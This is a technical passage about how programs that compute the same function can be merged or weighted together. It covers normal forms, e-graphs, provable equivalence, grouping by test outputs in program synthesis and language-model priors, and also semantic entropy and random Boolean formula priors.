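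According to BusyBeaverWiki, this is the longest normal form of any 34-bit term. For 35-bit terms, the longest normal form is more than 38 trillion bits, and no computable function of a term's length bounds the maximum. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) describes a 49-bit term that reduces to a numeral larger than Graham's number, which is far too large to write out as a tower of powers.

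When a program takes no input and outputs data, its normal form is little more than the data written out. Tromp's 2006 paper represents a string of bits as a list of nested pairs $\lambda z.\,z\,P\,Q$, where $P$ is the first bit (true for 0, false for 1) and $Q$ is the rest of the list. A pair takes 8 bits apart from its contents, so each 0 takes 15 bits and each 1 takes 14, regardless of the preceding bits. Under a prior on these normal forms, the strings that continue the data with a 1 therefore always have twice the total weight of those that continue it with a 0. Even after a million zeros, the next bit would be 1 with probability 2/3. Patterns in the data don't affect the predictions because the prior excludes every program that generates a pattern.

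A program that takes an input fares better, because the input can hold up the reduction. Write $I$ for $\lambda x.\,x$ and consider

$$\lambda n.\;n\,I\,(\lambda x.\,x\,x\,x\,x)\,2.$$

This is a normal form, since nothing in it can be reduced until $n$ is replaced by a numeral. Then $n\,I$ reduces to $I$ and disappears, and the rest reduces to 65,536 as before. The term has 46 bits. Without $n\,I$ it has 36 bits but isn't a normal form, and its normal form has 327,688 bits. The same trick works at every place where a program on numerals could be reduced, and adds around ten bits each time. So a prior on normal forms can still represent every computable function on numerals without enormous programs, but it still contains duplicates. The 46-bit and 327,688-bit terms compute the same constant function on numerals, and beta-reduction will never merge them.

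### Algebraic laws

Programming languages with built-in operations allow more merging, because we can use laws such as $x \times 1 = x$. To get normal forms from a set of laws, we apply each law in only one direction, for example by replacing $x \times 1$ with $x$. Rewriting with $x + y = y + x$ would then swap the two terms forever, so we usually order all expressions and swap two neighbours only if they are out of order. As with beta-reduction, this gives a canonical form for the laws only if rewriting always stops and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

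*Program synthesis*, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, uses such rules to avoid testing the same function again and again. Smith and Albarghouthi's 2019 method, which *Synbit* (2021) describes briefly, generates only programs in normal form. If the search builds large programs from smaller ones and $x \times 1$ isn't in normal form, it can drop $x \times 1$ once and never build anything from it, because no program that contains it is in normal form either. *ImageEye* (2023), a synthesizer for editing batches of images, extends this to programs that still have gaps, pruning any whose finished parts a rewrite rule can already simplify.

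A program can have billions of duplicates. A sum of ten different variables has $10!$ orders and 4,862 ways to place the brackets, so it can be written as about 17.6 billion texts of the same length. A sum that adds the same variable ten times can be written in only 4,862 ways. If the variables' names are equally long, every text of either sum has the same probability. Discarding duplicates therefore gives the two sums equal weight, while adding up the duplicates' probabilities makes the first sum $10!$ (about 3.6 million) times as probable as the second. This difference matters to a predictor, which averages over all the functions that fit the data, but not to a synthesizer that only needs one correct program.

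Discarding can also hurt a synthesizer if the text it keeps is longer than the ones it drops. Shepherd, Kammar and Polgreen (2026), in *NSynC*, tested this with a typed lambda calculus that has pairs and case distinctions but no general recursion. All its programs halt, so complete merging isn't ruled out. Their normal forms drop a case distinction if both branches are the same, and fix the order in which a program examines its conditions. "$a$ and $b$" then always becomes "if $a$, then (if $b$, then true, else false), else false", never the version that examines $b$ first. Shepherd and colleagues prove that every program in the language has exactly one such normal form.

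NSynC's developers compared it with their own re-implementation of an older synthesizer, MYTH, on 166 random tasks. Each task had six input variables and 20 examples of the desired behaviour, and each run was limited to 60 seconds. On the tasks that both solved, NSynC was 8.93 times as fast (geometric mean). MYTH already searches only terms that beta-reduction can't simplify, so the speed-up comes only from merging the duplicates that remain.

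However, NSynC solved only 104 of the tasks, and the re-implemented MYTH solved those and 37 more. Shepherd and colleagues explain that a fixed order of conditions sometimes forces a program to have more branches, and the 20 examples then don't cover all of them. The average speed-up leaves these 37 tasks out, so it overstates the benefit of discarding duplicates.

### Equality saturation

Ordinary rewriting discards the old expression, so a step that looks useful can block a better one. Suppose a compiler is simplifying $(a \times 2)/2$. Shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it and is faster than multiplying. The compiler may therefore replace $a \times 2$ with $a \ll 1$, but then it can't cancel the two 2s.

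*Equality saturation* avoids this by keeping all the versions in an *e-graph*, a data structure first developed for theorem proving. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) traces e-graphs to work by Kozen in 1977 and Nelson in 1980. An e-graph groups equivalent expressions into *e-classes*. The members of an e-class are *e-nodes*, which are operations whose arguments are e-classes rather than particular expressions, so one e-node can stand for a huge number of texts. For the sum of ten variables, 1,023 e-classes (one for each non-empty subset of the variables) with 57,012 e-nodes represent all 17.6 billion texts.

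Applying a rule adds the new expression to the e-graph and merges its e-class with that of the old one. If this merges $b$ with $c$, then $f(b)$ and $f(c)$ must merge too, which may cause further merges. The process ends when no rule adds anything new, or when time runs out. A final step, *extraction*, picks the best expression in an e-class by some measure, such as length or speed.

Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020), in *egg*, a software library for equality saturation, work through the example $(a \times 2)/2$. The rules replace $x \times 2$ with $x \ll 1$, $(x \times y)/z$ with $x \times (y/z)$, $x/x$ with 1 and $x \times 1$ with $x$. (The rule for $x/x$ is safe here because it only applies to 2/2.) When no rule adds anything new, the e-graph has four e-classes:

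$$A = \{a,\; A \times O,\; D/T\}, \quad D = \{A \times T,\; A \ll O\}, \quad O = \{1,\; T/T\}, \quad T = \{2\}.$$

$A$ contains itself as an argument, so it represents infinitely many expressions, including $a$, $a \times 1$ and $a \times 1 \times 1$.

Extraction with length as the cost finds the shortest text in the e-class and discards the rest, as the shortest-program prior does. But the e-graph also makes it possible to add up the weights. Each expression belongs to at most one e-class, so nothing counts twice, and the weight of an e-class $c$ satisfies

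$$W(c) = \sum_{g(c_1, \dots, c_k) \in c} 2^{-|g|}\, W(c_1) \cdots W(c_k),$$

where $|g|$ is the length of the symbol $g$ in bits. If the e-graph has cycles, the total weight is the smallest non-negative solution of these equations.

For example, if we write each of the six symbols $a$, 1, 2, $\times$, $/$ and $\ll$ with 3 bits, and put operations before their arguments so no brackets are needed, then $W(T) = 1/8$ and $W(O) = 1/8 + 1/512$. Substituting these values into the other two equations gives $W(A) \approx 0.1271$. The text $a$ alone has weight 0.125, so the infinitely many duplicates add only about 1.7%. In the sum of ten variables, by contrast, any single text has less than one 17-billionth of the class weight.

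This calculation covers only the expressions the rules have reached. The example has no rule for swapping factors, so $1 \times a$ is missing from $A$, and 0.1271 is a lower bound on the full class weight. More rules can raise the bound, but they also make the e-graph larger, and often they never stop adding to it.

Willsey and colleagues measured how quickly e-graphs confirm equalities. TASO, a system for optimizing deep-learning models, had produced a set of equalities and used the theorem prover Z3 to verify them from trusted axioms. Willsey and colleagues repeated part of this verification by putting both sides of each equality into an e-graph, applying the axioms as rewrite rules, and checking whether the two sides ended up in the same e-class. Z3 took 24.65 seconds, while their library took 1.56 seconds, or 0.52 seconds when it handled the equalities in a batch. This shows that merging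 by known laws can be fast, but it is little evidence of how much merging would shrink a search through unknown programs. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis with Counterexample-Guided E-graphs*, a work-in-progress report by Frankel, Schneider and colleagues, uses an e-graph for such a search, building larger candidate programs from smaller ones.

Later versions can express more kinds of equivalence. One, egglog, adds rules that derive new facts from stored ones. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) uses egglog to track relations between the arrays of numbers in those frameworks.

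Bound variables are harder for e-graphs. De Bruijn indices can give the same variable different numbers in different places. For example, $\lambda x.\,x\,(\lambda y.\,x)$ becomes $\lambda\,1\,(\lambda\,2)$, so if an expression containing $x$ appeared in both places, an e-graph would store it twice. *Slotted e-graphs* leave the variables open, as slots. As *Categorical E-Graphs for Lambda Calculi* (2025) explains, they try to store $a + b$ and $c + d$ once, up to renaming. The two sums don't become equal, because each use of the stored expression specifies which variables fill the slots. *Lifting E-Graphs* (2026) simplifies the idea by giving up renamings that permute the variables and recording only which variables an expression doesn't use. *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (2026) combines slots with operations that take an unordered collection of arguments. A sum of ten variables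 is then a single operation on a collection of ten, so it needs no rules for order or brackets.

### Provable equivalence

A formal theory of arithmetic can prove by induction that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to $n$ is equivalent to $n(n+1)/2$ for every $n$, which rewrite rules for expressions can't show. Merging all programs that such a theory proves equivalent merges many more equivalent pairs than rewriting with a fixed list of laws, though it still misses some.

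An algorithm can list all proofs of the theory by going through all texts and checking which are valid proofs. It can therefore approximate the weight of a program $p$'s provable class from below. It starts with $2^{-|p|}$ and adds $2^{-|q|}$ the first time it finds a proof that another program $q$ is equivalent to $p$, so the total grows towards the weight of the class. No algorithm can approximate the weight of the full class from below for every program.

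The length of the shortest provably equivalent program can also be approximated, but from above, like $K$ for strings. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, calls this length $K''$ and mentions priors for inductive inference as a possible use of such short descriptions. Hutter notes that the complexity of the program's text would be a poor substitute because it also counts parts that don't affect the output, such as code that never runs.

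Listing proofs also gives a good bound on the gap between the summed weight and the weight of the shortest program. Suppose the provable class of $f$ weighs more than $2^{-k}$. We go through the proofs and group the programs they connect. Whenever a group's weight reaches $2^{-k}$, we add it to a list unless it contains a program from a group already there. The groups, as they were when listed, share no programs and each weigh at least $2^{-k}$, so there are at most $2^k$ of them and a position on the list takes only $k$ bits. A program that contains $k$ and the position of $f$'s group can rebuild the list up to that point, pick a program from the group and run it on the input.

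This program uses $k$ bits for the position, about $2 \log_2 k$ bits for $k$, and a constant number of bits for the instructions. The theory can check the finite computation that finds the group, so it also proves that the new program belongs to the class. A provable class of weight $2^{-50}$ therefore contains a program of about 61 bits plus the constant. For a full class of the same weight, the best general bound above guarantees only a program of roughly 100 bits.

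A predictor that adds up the weights of provably equivalent programs makes the same predictions as the original program prior, so it doesn't need any of these proofs. If a predictor instead discards duplicates, its predictions change as it finds proofs, even without new data. In Soares's example, one 4-bit program predicts 0 and three equivalent 5-bit programs predict 1. Before the predictor finds any proof, it gives 1 a probability of 3/5. The first proof removes one of the three programs and lowers the probability to 1/2, and the second lowers it to 1/3. If two of these programs are equivalent but this can't be proved, the predictor keeps both forever.

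Hutter uses proofs of equivalence for speed. Given a program $p^*$, his algorithm, $M_{p^*}$, computes the same function by running three processes in parallel:

- The first process gets 10% of the computing time and lists proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program $p$ is equivalent to $p^*$ and never takes longer than a time bound $t_p$, it stores $p$ and $t_p$.
- The second also gets 10%. It computes the stored time bounds for the current input $x$ and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
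- The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then starts again with the best program at that point for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

The restarts prevent the algorithm from getting stuck with a slow program when a better one turns up. Hutter proves that for every $p$ with such a proof, the running time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

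where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound itself, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on $x$. If $p^*$ is bubble sort, the algorithm will sort sufficiently long lists about as fast as merge sort, up to a factor of 5, although nobody has told it about merge sort. But $c_p$ is more than $2^{l}$ if the proof has $l$ bits. With a proof of 1,000 bits, the lists would have to be longer than any that could exist before the speed-up paid off.

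In principle, this removes the conflict between short programs and fast ones. The instructions for listing proofs and dividing up the time have a fixed length. Combining them with the shortest program provably equivalent to $p^*$ gives a program of $K''$ bits plus a constant. Up to the terms above, this program is as fast as any provably equivalent program with a provable time bound. A prior that favours short texts therefore doesn't have to favour slow methods for very long inputs. With the lengths from the opening example, though, the accelerated bubble sort would be shorter than merge sort only if the constant were below 300 bits, and the constant has to include a complete proof checker.

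Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out that $M_{p^*}$, which exploits all the provable equivalences, isn't itself provably equivalent to $p^*$. $M_{p^*}$ returns the right answers only if the theory never proves a false equivalence, and the theory can't prove that it never does without also proving its own consistency.

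## Merging programs by their outputs on test inputs

Rewriting and proofs merge two programs only if they guarantee that the programs agree on every input. It takes less computation to merge programs that are observationally equivalent, meaning that their outputs match on a few test inputs, but this also merges some programs that compute different functions.

### Building programs from the bottom up

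Program synthesizers use this method in *bottom-up enumeration*, which starts with the smallest expressions and combines them into larger ones. *Recursive Program Synthesis* (Albarghouthi, Gulwani and Kincaid, 2013) describes Escher, a synthesizer that stores each expression with its *value vector*, the list of its outputs on the user's examples. Suppose the user wants the length of a list and supplies the inputs [], [2] and [1, 2]. The constant 0 has the vector (0, 0, 0), and the test "is the list empty?" has (true, false, false). Escher discards any new expression whose vector it has already stored.

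Comparing outputs merges far more programs than algebraic laws do. *TRANSIT* (Udupa, Raghavan and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that fills in the details of communication protocols from examples. In one illustration, the variables have the values $a=5$, $b=3$, $c=4$ in the first example and $a=3$, $b=1$, $c=2$ in the second. The expressions $a+b$, $b+a$ and $c+c$ all have the output vector (8, 4), so the tool keeps only one of them.

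Merging can make a search much smaller and faster. In the small arithmetic language of *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026), several thousand expressions nested up to three deep have only a few dozen different value vectors. Escher took 0.55 seconds with merging and 67 seconds without it to find a program that repeats every item of a list. It took 1.5 seconds to find a program that builds balanced trees, but ran out of memory without merging.

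Discarding duplicates loses no solution as long as an expression's value on each example depends only on the values of its parts on that example:

$$\text{value of } g(e_1, \dots, e_k) \text{ on } x \;=\; g(\text{value of } e_1 \text{ on } x,\; \dots,\; \text{value of } e_k \text{ on } x).$$

Replacing $e_1$ with another expression that has the same vector leaves the vector of the whole program unchanged. So if a program that fits the examples contains a discarded expression, replacing that expression with the one the synthesizer kept gives another program that fits. *EcoSearch* (2024) adds that if the search goes through expressions in order of increasing cost, the replacement never raises the program's cost, so the search always keeps a lowest-cost solution. The grammar must also allow the kept expression where the discarded one appeared, which it may not.

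A new example can split a class, and a discarded program may then be the correct one. Udupa and colleagues show this with the maximum of $a$ and $b$. TRANSIT starts with the example $a=0$, $b=-1$, where the maximum is 0, and proposes the program "$a$". The theorem prover Z3 checks this against a full specification and finds that it fails for $a=0$, $b=1$. With this example added, TRANSIT proposes "if $b-1$ is zero then $b$, else $a$", which fails for $b=2$. The third proposal, "if $b>a$ then $b$, else $a$", is correct. It had the same output as "$a$" on the first example, so a search that never revisited discarded duplicates could have missed it. TRANSIT avoids this by restarting the enumeration after every new example.

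### Local variables and side effects

The rule for replacing parts fails when a part has no value of its own on the examples. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loop that goes through a list and updates a running value, acc, using each item, elem. With the body acc + elem and a starting value of 0, the loop turns [1, 2, 4] into 7. The list alone doesn't determine the value of acc + elem, because acc depends on what the same body did in the previous steps. Older synthesizers therefore had to try loop bodies one by one without merging them.

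Li and colleagues solve this by evaluating all candidate bodies together. On the list [1, 2, 4], every body starts with acc = 0 and elem = 1, so the algorithm can group the bodies by their first result. Each group's result becomes its value of acc in the second step, where the group may split again. Two bodies end up in the same class if they received the same values of the local variables and returned the same results. For example, acc + elem and 2 × acc + 1 share a class because both return 1, 3 and 7 on this list, although they return 5 and 1 respectively on the list [5].

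Recursion raises the same problem, because a recursive call refers to a program that doesn't exist yet. Escher asks the user for the result of the call, which can make a wrong program look right. For example, suppose a program for computing the length of a list returns 0 for lists of length one, and otherwise calls itself on the list without its first item and adds 1. On [1, 2], the user answers that [2] has length 1, so the program seems to return the correct length, 2. Using its own result for [2], which is 0, it would return 1. Escher therefore adds [2] to the examples and checks the program there too.

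Merging programs by their outputs can also fail when the programs change stored data. One expression might find the smallest item of [3, 1, 2] by sorting the list in place, and another by scanning it. Both return 1. If the program then adds the last item of the list, the total is 4 after sorting and 3 after scanning, so the two expressions aren't interchangeable. Ferdowsi and Peleg, in *Bottom-Up Synthesis of Memory Mutations with Separation Logic (Artifact)*, use a logic for reasoning about memory to track these changes along with the outputs, and prove that their merging loses no solutions.

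### Class weights on a sample

A synthesizer that keeps only the cheapest expression for each value vector applies the shortest-program rule to observational classes. It could also add up the weights, much as one can in an e-graph. Take a language with the symbols $x$, 1 and +, each 2 bits long, and write + before its arguments. Let $W(v)$ be the total weight of all expressions that have the value $v$ when $x = 1$. Then

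$$W(1) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12, \qquad W(2) = \tfrac14\,W(1)^2 = \tfrac1{16}, \qquad W(3) = \tfrac14 \cdot 2\,W(1)\,W(2) = \tfrac1{64}.$$

The last number covers 16 expressions of 10 bits each, and the calculation never lists them.

Adding the test input $x = 2$ splits the class with value 3 into four, for the functions 3, $x+2$, $2x+1$ and $3x$. Their weights are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 3 : 1 and still add up to 1/64. More test inputs always divide the weight among more classes without changing the total.

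### A language model as the prior

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) applies this kind of sum to Python programs. The prior comes from a language model, which gives every text a probability by predicting it piece by piece. Unlike $2^{-\text{length}}$, such a prior can favour a long program written in a familiar way over a short, odd one. The learner must identify a hidden function $f^*$ from a few examples and the answers to queries of the form "what is $f^*(x)$?".

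The algorithm draws a sample $S$ of $N$ inputs from a chosen distribution $\mu$ and puts two programs in the same class if they agree on all of $S$. Write $p(g)$ for the prior probability of a program $g$, and $p(g \mid D)$ for its posterior probability after the examples $D$ seen so far. The weight of a class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid D) = \sum_{g \in c} p(g \mid D).$$

The algorithm then repeats three steps until one class holds more than half the weight, and returns any program from that class:

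1. Choose the input $x$ in $S$ whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about the class the most.
2. Ask for $f^*(x)$.
3. Remove the classes that give a different answer, and rescale the rest.

Uncertainty here means entropy, the average surprise in bits. Since the programs are deterministic, Chan and Cotterell show that the expected reduction equals the entropy of the answer itself,

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x, D),$$

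where $p(y \mid x, D)$ is the total posterior probability of the programs that return $y$ on $x$.

Suppose three classes have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. One input separates the first class from the other two, and its answer has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Another input separates the third class from the other two, and its answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the algorithm asks about the first input. If the answer rules out the first class, the second class has a weight of 0.35/0.60, or 58%. The algorithm stops and returns a program from the second class, although the third class still has a 42% chance of being right.

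Grouping the programs affects when the algorithm stops. Without grouping, a single program text would need more than half the weight for the algorithm to stop, which is unlikely when a function can be written in many equally natural ways. Grouping doesn't affect which input the algorithm chooses, because summing the weights within each class leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

Chan and Cotterell also bound the number of queries. Call an answer worth at least $\gamma$ bits if even the most probable answer had a probability of at most $2^{-\gamma}$. Each such answer multiplies the weight of the true class by at least $2^\gamma$. If the true class starts with weight $w \le 1/2$, the algorithm therefore stops after at most

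$$\Big\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma} \log_2 \frac{1}{2w} \Big\rfloor + 1$$

queries. With $w = 1/1000$ and $\gamma = 1$, that is 9 queries. The algorithm returns a wrong class exactly when some class with a larger prior weight than the true one agrees with all the answers, since the answers never reorder the classes that remain.

### How far agreement on a sample generalizes

A program that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ may still be wrong elsewhere. Let $\mathrm{err}(f)$ be the probability that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on a new input from $\mu$. Chan and Cotterell adapt a classic bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $S$, every program $f$ in the class of $f^*$ satisfies

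$$\mathrm{err}(f) \le \frac{\ln(1/p(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

To prove the bound, consider a program $f$ with error $e$. It agrees with $f^*$ on $N$ independent inputs with probability $(1-e)^N \le \exp(-eN)$. If the error exceeds the bound, this probability is at most $\delta\,p(f)$. Summing over all such programs, the probability that any of them agrees with $f^*$ on all $N$ inputs is at most $\delta$, because the prior probabilities sum to at most 1.

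For a program with prior probability $2^{-40}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the numerator is 27.7 + 4.6 = 32.3, so a sample of 1,000 inputs limits the error to about 3.2%. But Chan and Cotterell use only 64 inputs in their main experiments, which gives a bound of about 50%. Even for a program with prior probability 1, the bound would be 7%.

Counting duplicates tightens the bound. The bound applies to functions, so $p(f)$ can include every text that computes $f$. If 1,024 equally probable texts compute the same function, their combined probability is $2^{-30}$ instead of $2^{-40}$, and the bound for 1,000 inputs falls from 3.2% to 2.5%. The bound still holds if some duplicates are missed, but it is looser.

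A larger sample tightens the bound but also splits the classes, as the second test input did above. The true class then starts with less weight, so the algorithm may need more queries to raise that weight above one half. Chan and Cotterell varied $N$ from 2 to 256 for three models. With larger samples, fewer runs converged on the true class, but those that did were more often correct on inputs outside the sample.

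### Results on CodeARC

No algorithm can add up the weights of all Python programs, so Chan and Cotterell sample 64 programs from the language model and run them on $S$. At the start, every sampled program that fits the examples counts equally. Sampling replaces the sum because a behaviour shared by many programs turns up often, even if each of those programs is rare. If the answers leave too few programs, the algorithm samples new ones with the answers in the prompt. It then weights each by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the new prompt.

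They tested the algorithm on *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions. The main baseline is the benchmark's own agent, a language model that chooses its queries, writes a program and decides when to stop. Both methods could use up to 30 input-output examples. The agent could also submit two candidate programs for checking and receive a counterexample if one was wrong. A simpler baseline returns a program from the largest class without making any queries. The table gives the results when each method starts with one example.

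| Model | Agent: accuracy | Agent: examples seen | Largest class, no queries: accuracy | Algorithm: accuracy | Algorithm: examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 19.0 | 14.6% | 16.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 16.6 | 17.9% | 21.2% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 19.6 | 16.8% | 23.0% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 11.1 | 21.7% | 33.5% | 10.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3% | 13.4 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 5.9 |
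| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 16.2 | 13.6% | 17.1% | 13.5 |

The algorithm beat the agent with every model except Ministral. The largest gain, 22 percentage points, came from Olmo 3 when it started with ten examples. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the accuracies.

The average numbers of examples in the table are a little misleading, because they are about what one would get by counting each run in which no sampled program fitted the answers as the full 30 examples. Such failures made up 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model. Runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average. Much of the apparent saving in queries therefore comes from finding a program that fits at all.

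Choosing the most informative queries saved only about one example per run compared with random queries, and accuracy differed by at most 6 percentage points across the selection rules tested. Extra sampling doesn't explain the gain over the agent. Chan and Cotterell drew 112 programs without queries, about as many as the algorithm samples in total, and returned one from the largest class. The full algorithm was significantly more accurate than this baseline for five of the six models.

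Its main weakness is the prior. If the hidden functions really were random draws from the prior and the sums were exact, a class with more than half the weight would be right more than half the time. In the experiments, only 28% to 48% of the runs that reached this threshold returned a correct program. Part of the shortfall is due to the benchmark's tester, which searches for inputs on which two programs differ and is therefore stricter than a check for agreement on $S$. But Chan and Cotterell also find that, before any queries, the largest class is the true one far less often than its weight suggests.

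### Voting by behaviour

Earlier systems used the same grouping without queries. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, sampled huge numbers of programs and discarded those that failed the tests in the problem statement. It grouped the rest by their outputs on further inputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. Chan and Cotterell note that two other methods, CodeT and MBR-exec, also grouped programs by their outputs to choose between them.

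By 2026, coding models more often worked as agents that test and revise their programs. In one CodeARC run, the hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different. The model's first program compared the items in pairs and passed the given examples. A counterexample then showed that the hidden function raised an error for certain kinds of items and the model's program didn't. The model rewrote its program using a set, which raises the same error, and the new program was correct. A vote among the first attempts could have missed the error, since programs that compare items in pairs would have agreed with each other.

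Voting works if correct programs agree and wrong ones fail in different ways. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time and otherwise makes one of 50 mistakes, each equally often. The correct group then has 30% of the samples and each wrong group has 1.4%. But if half of the programs are based on the same misreading of the problem, voting selects a wrong program, and drawing more samples makes this outcome more certain. Even though the samples are drawn independently, they come from one model, so its misconceptions can cause the same error in many of them.

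A group can also be large because the test inputs are too easy. Chan and Cotterell record the same error output whenever a program crashes or exceeds the time limit, so programs that crash on every test input form a single class, even if their bugs differ. Harder test inputs can break up such a group, but not a group of programs that share the same misreading, because those programs agree on every input. Only outside information, such as the true output on an input where the misreading matters, can rule them out. In the table, queries raised accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points over returning the largest class immediately.

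### Semantic entropy

The same sum works for answers in ordinary language, where the texts are sentences and the classes are meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to detect *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the model gives a different one each time. They sample ten answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and compute

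$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\log P(c), \qquad P(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of the sentence $s$. If "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital is Paris" and "Lyon" are equally probable, the entropy over sentences is 2 bits, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.81 bits.

In practice, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of an answer, so that long answers don't count for less just because they are long. They say this has little theoretical justification. A simpler version ignores the probabilities and counts the answers in each group, and it performs about as well.

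Sentences can't be run on test inputs, so another language model judges whether two answers imply each other. The procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each group. This is enough if the model's judgements of sameness are transitive, but they may not be, and then the groups can depend on the order of the answers. The method can also separate answers over differences that don't matter. A model that was asked for the launch date of a television service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

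Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, entropy over sentences scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

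If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in every sample, all its answers fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a fact the model knows well. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to detect such errors. As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, the score depends only on the model's own output distribution, so it can't distinguish a question the model answers correctly from one it gets wrong just as consistently.

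## The priors that small languages and neural networks induce

In a small language, one can list the programs, run them all and add up the exact weight of each class. Consider the formulas that join two literals with AND ($\land$) or OR ($\lor$), where a literal is $x$, $y$ or one of their negations, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. There are $4 \cdot 4 \cdot 2 = 32$ such formulas, and 16 possible functions of two variables:

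- True has four formulas ($x \lor \bar x$, $\bar x \lor x$, $y \lor \bar y$ and $\bar y \lor y$), and False has the same four with $\land$.
- Each of the four literals has two formulas, such as $x \land x$ and $x \lor x$.
- Each of the eight functions like $x \land y$ or $\bar x \lor y$ has two formulas, one for each order.
- XOR, which is true if exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is true, has none, and neither does its negation.

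All 32 formulas are equally long, so a program prior makes them equally probable. Each constant function gets 1/8, and each of the other twelve functions that have formulas gets 1/16. If we keep only one formula per function, all fourteen get 1/14, so the preference for constants comes entirely from duplicate formulas.

### Formulas of every length

With three connectives there are 10,240 formulas, and they cover all 16 functions. We can define a prior on formulas of every length with a machine that reads coin flips. The first flip decides between a literal and a connective. If it is a literal, two more flips choose which one. If it is a connective, one more flip chooses $\land$ or $\lor$, and the machine then reads the two subformulas the same way. Each literal takes 3 bits and each connective takes 2, so a formula with $m$ connectives and $m + 1$ literals takes $5m + 3$ bits.

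*And/Or trees revisited* (Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues, 2003) calculates the probability that this process produces each function, which is the class weight $W$. The table compares $W$ with $S$, the weight of a single shortest formula.

| Function | Length of shortest formula | $S$ | $W$ | $W/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.160 | 1.3 |
| $x \land y$ | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.0235 | 6 |
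| True | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.0864 | 22 |
| $x$ XOR $y$ | 18 bits | 0.0000038 | 0.00064 | 167 |

Both priors favour simple functions, but to different degrees. $S$ makes $x$ 32,768 times as probable as XOR, while $W$ makes it only about 250 times as probable. $S$ gives True and $x \land y$ the same probability, while $W$ makes True 3.7 times as probable. XOR's 16 shortest formulas together supply only a tenth of its class weight, and longer formulas supply the rest.

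### Very large random formulas

Another way to get a prior is to make all formulas of one size equally probable and let the size grow without limit. Hanno Lefmann and Petr Savický proved that the probability of each function then converges. Chauvin and colleagues gave another proof, which also provides a way to calculate the limiting probabilities. They write an equation for each function that counts its formulas by the pairs of smaller formulas that combine into them, then solve the equations together.

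For two variables, the limiting probability is 0.209 for True, 0.067 for $x$, 0.038 for $x \land y$ and 0.0023 for XOR. The constants are now the most probable because the one-literal formulas, which gave $x$ most of its probability before, no longer count. For three variables, True is about two million times as probable as the XOR of all three.

Functions whose smallest formulas are the same size can still have different limiting probabilities. Both $x \land y \land z$ and $(x \land y) \lor z$ need two connectives, but the limiting probability of $x \land y \land z$ is 3.6 times as high. If different orders and bracketings are counted separately, $x \land y \land z$ has 12 smallest formulas and $(x \land y) \lor z$ has only 4.

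Kozik (2008), in *Subcritical pattern languages for and/or trees*, made the link between probability and size precise for large numbers of variables. Let $f$ be a fixed function that isn't constant, and let $L(f)$ be the number of literals in its smallest formula, counting repetitions. Among all formulas with $n$ literals over $k$ variables, take the share that computes $f$, and let $P_k(f)$ be the limit of this share as $n$ goes to infinity. Then there is a positive constant $B_f$ such that

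$$P_k(f) \sim B_f\, k^{-L(f)-1} \quad \text{as } k \to \infty.$$

The published proof shows only that $P_k(f)$ stays between two positive multiples of $k^{-L(f)-1}$. Kozik states that the same technique gives the constant.

For example, $x \land y$ has $L = 2$ and XOR has $L = 4$, so for large $k$, doubling the number of variables divides the probability of $x \land y$ by about 8 and that of XOR by about 32.

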